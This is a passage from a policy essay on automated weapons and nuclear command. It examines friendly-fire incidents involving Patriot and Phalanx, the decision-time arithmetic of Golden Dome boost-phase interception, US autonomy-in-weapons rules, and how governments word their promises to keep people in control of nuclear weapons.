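A person fired in three of the four cases, so keeping a human in the loop would not have prevented those three. More automation might have helped in two. A program that checked altitude and civilian flight paths could have warned Captain Rogers that the aircraft was climbing along an airway. A lock that blocked firing until the command centre replied would have stopped the operator near Tehran, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire in a real attack that cut its communications. Less automation might have helped in the two Patriot cases, since both began when the computer misclassified an aircraft.

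### Hitting an ICBM while its engines burn

The United States now wants to apply an engagement loop of this kind to nuclear missiles. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) quotes the order's requirement for large numbers of space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept", which means hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. An interceptor would wait in orbit and dive into the missile as it rose.

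Boost-phase interception is attractive because a missile is easiest to find at this stage, when its plume is bright and it has not yet released its warheads or the decoys that confuse later defences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022), says that an early intercept avoids many of the technical problems of later ones, but that no American boost-phase system has got past development. Supporters of missile defence see this as a failure of commitment, and the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) blames inconsistent priorities and funding.

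The engines do not burn for long. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence used 170 seconds for a typical solid-fuel ICBM and 240 for a liquid-fuel one. *The “Golden Dome”*, a 2026 paper for one of the society's meetings, estimates that a system could not fire until about 45 seconds after a solid-fuel missile ignites, even automatically. It would usually need at least another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket was an ICBM on an attacking path. For a missile that burns for 170 seconds, this leaves

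170 − 45 − 30 = 95 seconds

for the interceptor's flight. The 30 seconds are not all available to a person, because the sensors need some of them to measure the missile's path. If that takes 20 seconds, an officer has ten.

Planners can allow more time to decide only by putting more interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. The distance an interceptor can cover is roughly proportional to its flight time, and the area it can defend is proportional to the square of that distance. The number of interceptors therefore rises with the inverse square of the flight time. *The “Golden Dome”* puts the requirement at 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel ICBM, with 30 seconds for assessment. If that figure goes with a 170-second burn, the requirement for other assessment times, d, is about

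N = 4,000 × (95 / (125 − d))²

| Seconds to assess the launch | Seconds left for the interceptor's flight | Interceptors needed for one ICBM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | About 2,300 |
| 15 | 110 | About 3,000 |
| 30 | 95 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 65 | About 8,500 |
| 90 | 35 | About 29,500 |

One extra minute for assessment multiplies the size of the system about sevenfold. At 125 seconds, no number of interceptors would be enough, so the system could not allow the seven minutes that a president might have to decide on retaliation. The pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers, because the formula leaves out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate.

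A larger attack would require more interceptors, and the same paper gives 40,000 for ten ICBMs launched together. An adversary could also build missiles that burn faster. If the missile burned for 120 seconds and assessment took 30 seconds, the interceptor would have 45 seconds to fly, and the formula gives about 18,000 interceptors for a single missile.

Designers can ease the time pressure by giving interceptors a second chance to hit a missile after its engines stop. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), a technical review, examines a proposal called Brilliant Swarms, which would intercept missiles during boost, the ascent that follows and the long coast through space. Later shots give a person more time to decide but lose some of the advantages of early ones. The proposal presents interception in boost and ascent as its main addition to existing defences. The review finds few public details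 of the interceptors that companies want to build, so nobody outside the programme can say how much time the real system would leave for a decision.

### Writing the order in advance

A boost-phase defence would therefore have to rely on pre-delegation. Officials would decide before any launch what the system may shoot at, and a person on duty would at most confirm or stop the shot. A rule might allow the system to fire at any rocket that rises from a listed missile field toward North America when leaders have put the defence on high alert.

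The hard part is telling peaceful rocket launches from attacks. If Russia and China together launched 100 rockets into orbit a year, and a system on permanent alert wrongly fired at 1 in 1,000 of them, it would attack a peaceful launch about once a decade. Officials could exclude launches announced in advance, but an attacker could falsely announce a missile launch as a space launch. Officials could also activate the system only in a crisis. This would put fewer peaceful rockets at risk, but any mistake would come when it was most dangerous.

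Defenders of autonomous weapons dispute that this removes human judgement. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. A commander cannot supervise a long-range missile after firing it, for example. On this view, people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before launch.

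Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes a nuclear version in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A president might approve one overall option, and autonomous systems already in the region would then find and strike the individual targets. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. In the same conversation, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, accepts that commanders would delegate decisions once a nuclear war had begun, but insists that a person must make the first decision.

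A decision made in advance can be better than one made during an engagement. Designers have months to consider a rule, test it against recorded flights and consult lawyers and pilots. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes in the middle of a gun battle. When a sea-skimming missile is three seconds from a ship, the crew has no time to decide, so any decision to fire has to be made beforehand.

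The people who write a rule can judge only the cases they think of. People set Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles in advance, and those criteria failed to distinguish a missile from a Tornado with no working IFF. That case was foreseeable, because aircraft do return to base with broken equipment. Other cases are much harder to list. A boost-phase rule would have to deal with an unannounced satellite launch, a missile test that goes off course, and a single missile fired by mistake while both governments are trying to calm a crisis. A person with ten seconds would probably not handle these well either. It is more useful to make the rule narrow, so that the system holds fire in any situation its designers did not consider, although this would also let some real attacks through.

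This matters more when a mistaken shot would do more harm. If Phalanx fires at an empty patch of sea, it wastes only ammunition, whereas shooting down another nuclear power's rocket is an attack on that country.

### Whether interception buys time

Supporters can also argue that a defence gives leaders more time for the far graver decision of whether to retaliate. If one missile is approaching, perhaps because of an accident, a president who expects to stop it has less reason to fire back before knowing more. Even if the interception failed, the president could still wait.

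In a large attack, the benefit would come from protecting the ICBM silos. If a defence stops a share s of the warheads, the earlier formula for surviving silos becomes

S = 400 × (1 − k(1 − s))ⁿ

If one warhead is aimed at each of 400 silos and has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, 40 silos survive. If a defence stops half the warheads, 220 survive, so the president loses much less by waiting. But at 4,000 interceptors for each ICBM, stopping even 100 launched together would take about 400,000. The argument that a defence lets the president wait is therefore plausible for an accidental launch or a small arsenal, but not for a massive Russian attack.

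A defence can also leave the other side less time to decide. Russian or Chinese leaders might fear that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that Golden Dome would stop the few they fired in return. They might then think it safer to fire early, while they still had enough missiles to overwhelm the defence. Stein and colleagues call space-based interceptors an expensive but brittle defence that would encourage destabilising responses, and think Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures. If so, the system would give the United States little protection but still give its rivals reasons to build more missiles or launch them sooner.

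### Mistaken salvos and systems that react to each other

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways a country can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, it does something it did not intend, for example because equipment fails. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not know that it is crossing a line that matters to its opponent. An automatic defence could cause either. A software fault might make it fire a salvo at a satellite launch, or it might follow its rules exactly and fire at a rocket that the other side regards as untouchable.

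Small interactions of this kind have already happened between friendly forces. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri. According to the Pentagon, the Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips used to decoy radar-guided missiles. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. Both ships' defences worked as designed, but nobody had made them safe to use together.

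In a similar incident on 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's warning equipment indicated that a hostile missile site was tracking it, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar. Nobody died, but a false classification by one side had led the other to make an apparently justified attack within moments.

The crews in these cases could call each other afterwards to work out what had happened, which would be much harder for rival nuclear powers. If American interceptors fired at a Chinese rocket by mistake, Chinese satellites might detect the interceptors' engine plumes near Chinese territory. If China had automatic rules for defending its satellites, it could respond before officials in either capital knew that the rocket launch was peaceful. No such exchange has occurred, and its likelihood depends on rules that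 neither country publishes. The two governments could reduce the risk without revealing those rules. They could require a person to approve any shot at a crewed platform or at another country's satellites, and delay automatic follow-up shots when the first target has not fired at anyone.

### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the current rules. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must test the weapons against adversaries who adapt and give operators clear ways to switch functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input.

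Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) sorts weapons into three groups. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

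In 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that US policy required a person somewhere in the decision to fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". The Pentagon's directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development, and three to approve them again before use.

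Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx fall largely outside this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships locally against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for ordinary control. It limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This limit would not have protected the Tornado's crew, because the computer had classified their aircraft as a missile.

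Golden Dome fits the exemption poorly. The text allows a networked weapon to defend an installation from elsewhere, but an interceptor that protects a continent from orbit is hardly "local defense". If the interceptor could select and engage missiles by itself, the text, read naturally, would require the senior officials to review it. The Pentagon could avoid the question by having an officer approve each shot, but with ten seconds to decide, the officer might add very little judgement.

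The central phrase is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping it from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. The US government has defended the vagueness. According to Just Security, its diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the setting. That is reasonable when comparing Phalanx with a slow drone, but it leaves an inspector unable to tell from the phrase alone whether ten seconds is enough.

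Other critics want the rules to cover more than the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Iran Air and Tornado cases support this, since the decisive errors came before anyone fired.

### Rules under revision

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI but directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to its use. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places responsibility for military AI inside the chain of command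 instead of with outside regulators.

Congress may set firmer requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft Senate defence bill that would write the review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could be especially useful for defences like Patriot, because a false missile track is a warning that another could occur, even if nobody fires at it. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

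Friendly fire is part of the debate again. Senator Gallego's office says he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops. The question has become more pressing because the Pentagon plans to field many more of these systems.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a temporary team called Project Agincourt will prepare the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The command would link combat units directly with companies so they could change equipment quickly as fighting changed.

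*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November declared the command's mission approved and set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement covers building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and gives the command no role in nuclear warning or missile defence.

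Its emphasis on rapid change could still conflict with the directive, which requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. Reviewers could not repeat the full process for software that changes every week, but they could approve a range of changes in advance, require tests for each new version, and hold a new review for anything outside the range. The tests would have to include the other automatic systems that a weapon is likely to meet, because testing each weapon alone would not have revealed how the Jarrett's gun would respond to the Missouri's chaff.

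## What a promise of human control has to contain

Vague wording also weakens governments' promises about nuclear weapons themselves. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. All five have now said in some form that people will stay in control, but their statements cover different steps between a warning and a launch, and none guarantees a leader time to think.

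### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise by nuclear-armed states in a joint working paper in 2022. According to Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), they promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it could cover the assessment of a warning. In 2023 the State Department proposed nearly the same sentence to other governments in a draft declaration on military AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Kimball notes that the current version leaves that sentence out.

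In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and each government published it in its own summary of their meeting.

The US Congress adopted a related principle in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That protects the role of the launch crews, who act only after the president has decided. The section sets no penalty and requires no reports. It also recommends AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure.

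The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demanded "human control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

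The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, but it is not legally binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

States that voted against the resolution did not necessarily oppose human control. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that France, Britain and the United States objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar. The text mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*,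 the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step toward "a global governance regime". It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

Russia made its own statement in a spring 2026 report for the NPT's review conference, saying that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by its highest military and political leaders. The newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* (2026) quotes this translation and describes the statement as, to its author's knowledge, Russia's first of its kind. The passage does not mention AI by name or exclude Perimeter, the system that reportedly passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership stops communicating. Because those officers are human, Russia could meet the human involvement part of its statement even if its leaders were dead.

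The United States also submitted a report for the conference, in which it promised to keep a person "in the loop" in every case for "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Political statement |
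| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decisions | Policy declared in law, with no penalty |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
| Russia, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and carrying out decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report |

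Governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but they have not formally renounced them, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November by Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. The Shenzhen summit that month produced a promise of talks on nuclear risks but no steps to manage them.

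### What the wording leaves out

Software in a warning chain could choose which tracks the staff see, write the statement of confidence and select three strike options. The president, with seven minutes to decide, could then read a one-page summary and approve an option. This arrangement would satisfy the US-China wording, because a person would have made the decision.

The 2022 wording is harder to satisfy, because choosing the tracks and writing the summary are plausibly "critical to informing" the decision. But an officer who clicks "accept" on each assessment is arguably involved, and the three governments have not publicly agreed on how much involvement is enough. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of human control and what qualifies as oversight among the open questions.

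In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026), the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, argued that the greatest dangers may lie in AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, rather than in AI authority over the weapons. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that ruling out an AI that takes control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

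STRATCOM, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI. Kimball quotes its head, Richard Correll, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The statement does not show that AI assesses missile warnings, since STRATCOM has many other uses for data analysis. But if AI did assess them, none of the promises would require the United States to tell anyone.

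Another gap concerns the options shown to a leader. Kimball warns that algorithms could devise a menu of "adaptive targeting" responses for a president with little time to act. A person would still choose from the menu, but its contents could heavily influence the choice. In the experiments described earlier, most people chose some form of retaliation when the list omitted the option not to launch.

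None of the commitments sets a minimum number of minutes for deliberation. The General Assembly expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows" in the resolution's preamble, but its demands include no time requirement.

The promises also do not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads, even when their target is a nuclear missile. Missile defence came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to a defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief asked in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM heading for the United States. The official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. A promise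 about "nuclear weapons employment" would not apply in either case, although mistakenly shooting down another nuclear power's rocket could start the crisis that the promise is meant to prevent.

### Reviews and tests

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some would test whether people can question a warning in practice, and others would change what has to happen before a launch.

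The fail-safe reviews described earlier are a natural place to start. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that reviewers can no longer assume human judgement remains central to decisions. Reviewers could first list every point between the sensors and the leader at which software removes, combines or summarises data, then ask whether somebody at each point can see the original evidence in the time available.

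Exercises could then test the staff by having them assess a simulated warning with the AI switched off. If they could not finish in time, they would depend on the software in a real attack, whatever their formal authority. In other exercises, organisers would plant errors in the software's output and count how many the staff caught. By the rule used earlier for detectors, staff would have to catch 60 planted errors in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. The exercises would have to run on separate computers, because test data on the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979.

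Poor results in an exercise would be more conclusive than good ones, because staff who cannot find errors when calm are unlikely to do better when frightened. Good results would not prove that people would remain in control in a real crisis. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that exercises are crucial but insufficient, and that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system under those conditions.

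### Evidence and time

A promise could also require independent confirmation before a leader orders a launch. The existing American rule, which calls for confirmation by two kinds of sensor, does not bind the president. On Blair's timetable, a binding rule would leave the president two to seven minutes to decide after radars confirm an ICBM attack.

A guaranteed minimum time for deliberation would be more demanding. A president has at most seven minutes after confirmation to decide whether to launch the ICBMs before impact, so any longer minimum would make the decision come too late. A government that promises its leader meaningful time therefore has to accept that it may lose the missiles in its silos, or adopt a delayed order.

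Some campaigners accept this. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), issued in July 2026 by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts, calls on states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning and other postures that depend on prompt retaliation.

Decision time is more useful if the leader knows how uncertain the warning is. The Arms Control Association notes that AI systems are known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. A disclosure rule could require every briefing to state which sensors detected the attack, which could have detected it but did not, and which conclusions came from software. At Mount Hebo in 1979, such a briefing would have clarified what NORAD meant by "high confidence in the system". The extra facts take time to read out, so staff would have to agree on a short format in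 advance.

### Separation and a second approval

Kimball wants AI used in early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and would ban AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and advises against it.

The United States kept its warning and launch computers separate when Marsh wrote in 1985, but this separation may become harder to maintain. Kimball says that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and warns that mistakes in setting up software for conventional operations could then cause accidental nuclear use. However, separating the computers does not stop a president from believing a false warning.

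A promise of human control might have to include a second person's approval. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, sorts the safeguards in nuclear command into three types and suggests applying them to military AI in general.

- Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example by checking codes.
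- Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can control.
- Soundness of command tests the order itself, by requiring more than one party to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and rogue systems. Torges observes that they often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and that it usually requires their agreement. The American system fits this pattern. It has elaborate checks that an order is genuine, but only soundness of command could stop a genuine order based on a false warning.

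Replacing launch crews with machines would remove one of the last opportunities to refuse a launch order. The 2025 defence act helps protect that opportunity by requiring human action, but the crews know almost nothing about the warning behind an order. A second approval would be more useful if it came from someone who had heard the warning staff. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that scientists and policy experts discussed calls for such "two-person rules" in Chicago in July 2025.

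Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two people would wrongly approve a launch on one false warning in ten. If they judged independently, both would approve a launch on only one in 100. If they relied on the same mistaken briefing, the figure could stay close to one in ten, so the second person should have a separate source of information. Suppose also that each would wrongly refuse to respond to one real attack in ten. If they judged independently, at least one would refuse in 19 percent of real attacks. This would be a serious drawback if the country could retaliate only during the warning. With submarines at sea, a mistaken refusal would delay the retaliation, and the country might lose its ICBMs.

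### Whether a rival could check

Governments may doubt promises they cannot verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep their nuclear weapons under human control. As with a dead hand, no government is likely to let a rival inspect the software, and even an inspector who saw the code could not be sure the same code would be running the next day.

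Some of the safeguards do not depend on a rival's compliance. A country that gets better at catching its own false alarms benefits even if its rival does nothing, provided the extra checks do not delay its response for longer than its forces can survive. By contrast, a country that gives up missiles may be weaker if its rival cheats.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
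| Fail-safe reviews and exercises | None | Published summaries |
| Disclosure of uncertainty | A little more to hear or read | Almost nothing |
| Separation of warning from launch | Little, since people already pass on the order | Almost nothing |
| Confirmation by two kinds of sensor | On Blair's timing, no order before minute 10 to 15 | The published rule |
| Minimum time to deliberate | May prevent an ICBM launch before impact | The published rule, or barriers on silos |
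| Second person's approval | The time needed to reach and brief that person | The published rule |

A government could adopt every measure in the table unilaterally, but verification matters if it wants the promise to reassure others. Russian leaders would have little reason to trust an American safeguard they couldn't see, and it would not prevent a Russian mistake. Physical changes, such as barriers on silos, provide better evidence than statements about software.

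Other steps would give rivals some information without exposing code. The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Kimball suggests that they report to a standing group of government experts. Perry World House adds that AI's commercial origins could help, because an agreement could refer to standards and testing practices that are already partly public. These steps would not catch a government determined to lie, but they would give officials a common vocabulary and a reason to ask questions when a report changed.

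### Whether states would give up speed

The objection about speed is strongest for interceptors, which may have only seconds to fire, and for ICBMs in silos. It is weak for submarines at sea, which can retaliate hours later. A single standard for all three would be too loose for retaliation or impossible to meet for interception. Governments could instead promise a minimum time for deciding on nuclear retaliation and make separate rules about which objects an interceptor may attack automatically.

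They could also keep fast software and use the time it saves to question the warning. A text that explicitly allowed such uses would address the main objection France, Britain and the United States raised at the United Nations, and might appeal to China for the same reason. It might not win their votes, since the Trump administration also opposes global rules on military AI in general. Russia has said it will not pursue risk-reduction measures through the group of nuclear-weapon states, according to *Messages from Moscow*.

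Governments may also prefer to avoid commitments while the technology changes. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover systems that will still be changing for years. This argument is more convincing for large warning networks than for ordinary chatbots, which a single analyst can start using in an afternoon, as the false report on the Chinese ship showed. Rules about who must see the original evidence would stay useful longer than rules about particular models.

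A unilateral promise is easy to make but also easy to withdraw. The State Department's declaration no longer contains its sentence on nuclear weapons, and Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because they can be changed. Legislation would last longer, since a later Congress would have to pass another law to repeal it. Congress could build on the 2025 act by requiring the Pentagon to hold the exercises described above and report the results to committees with security clearance.
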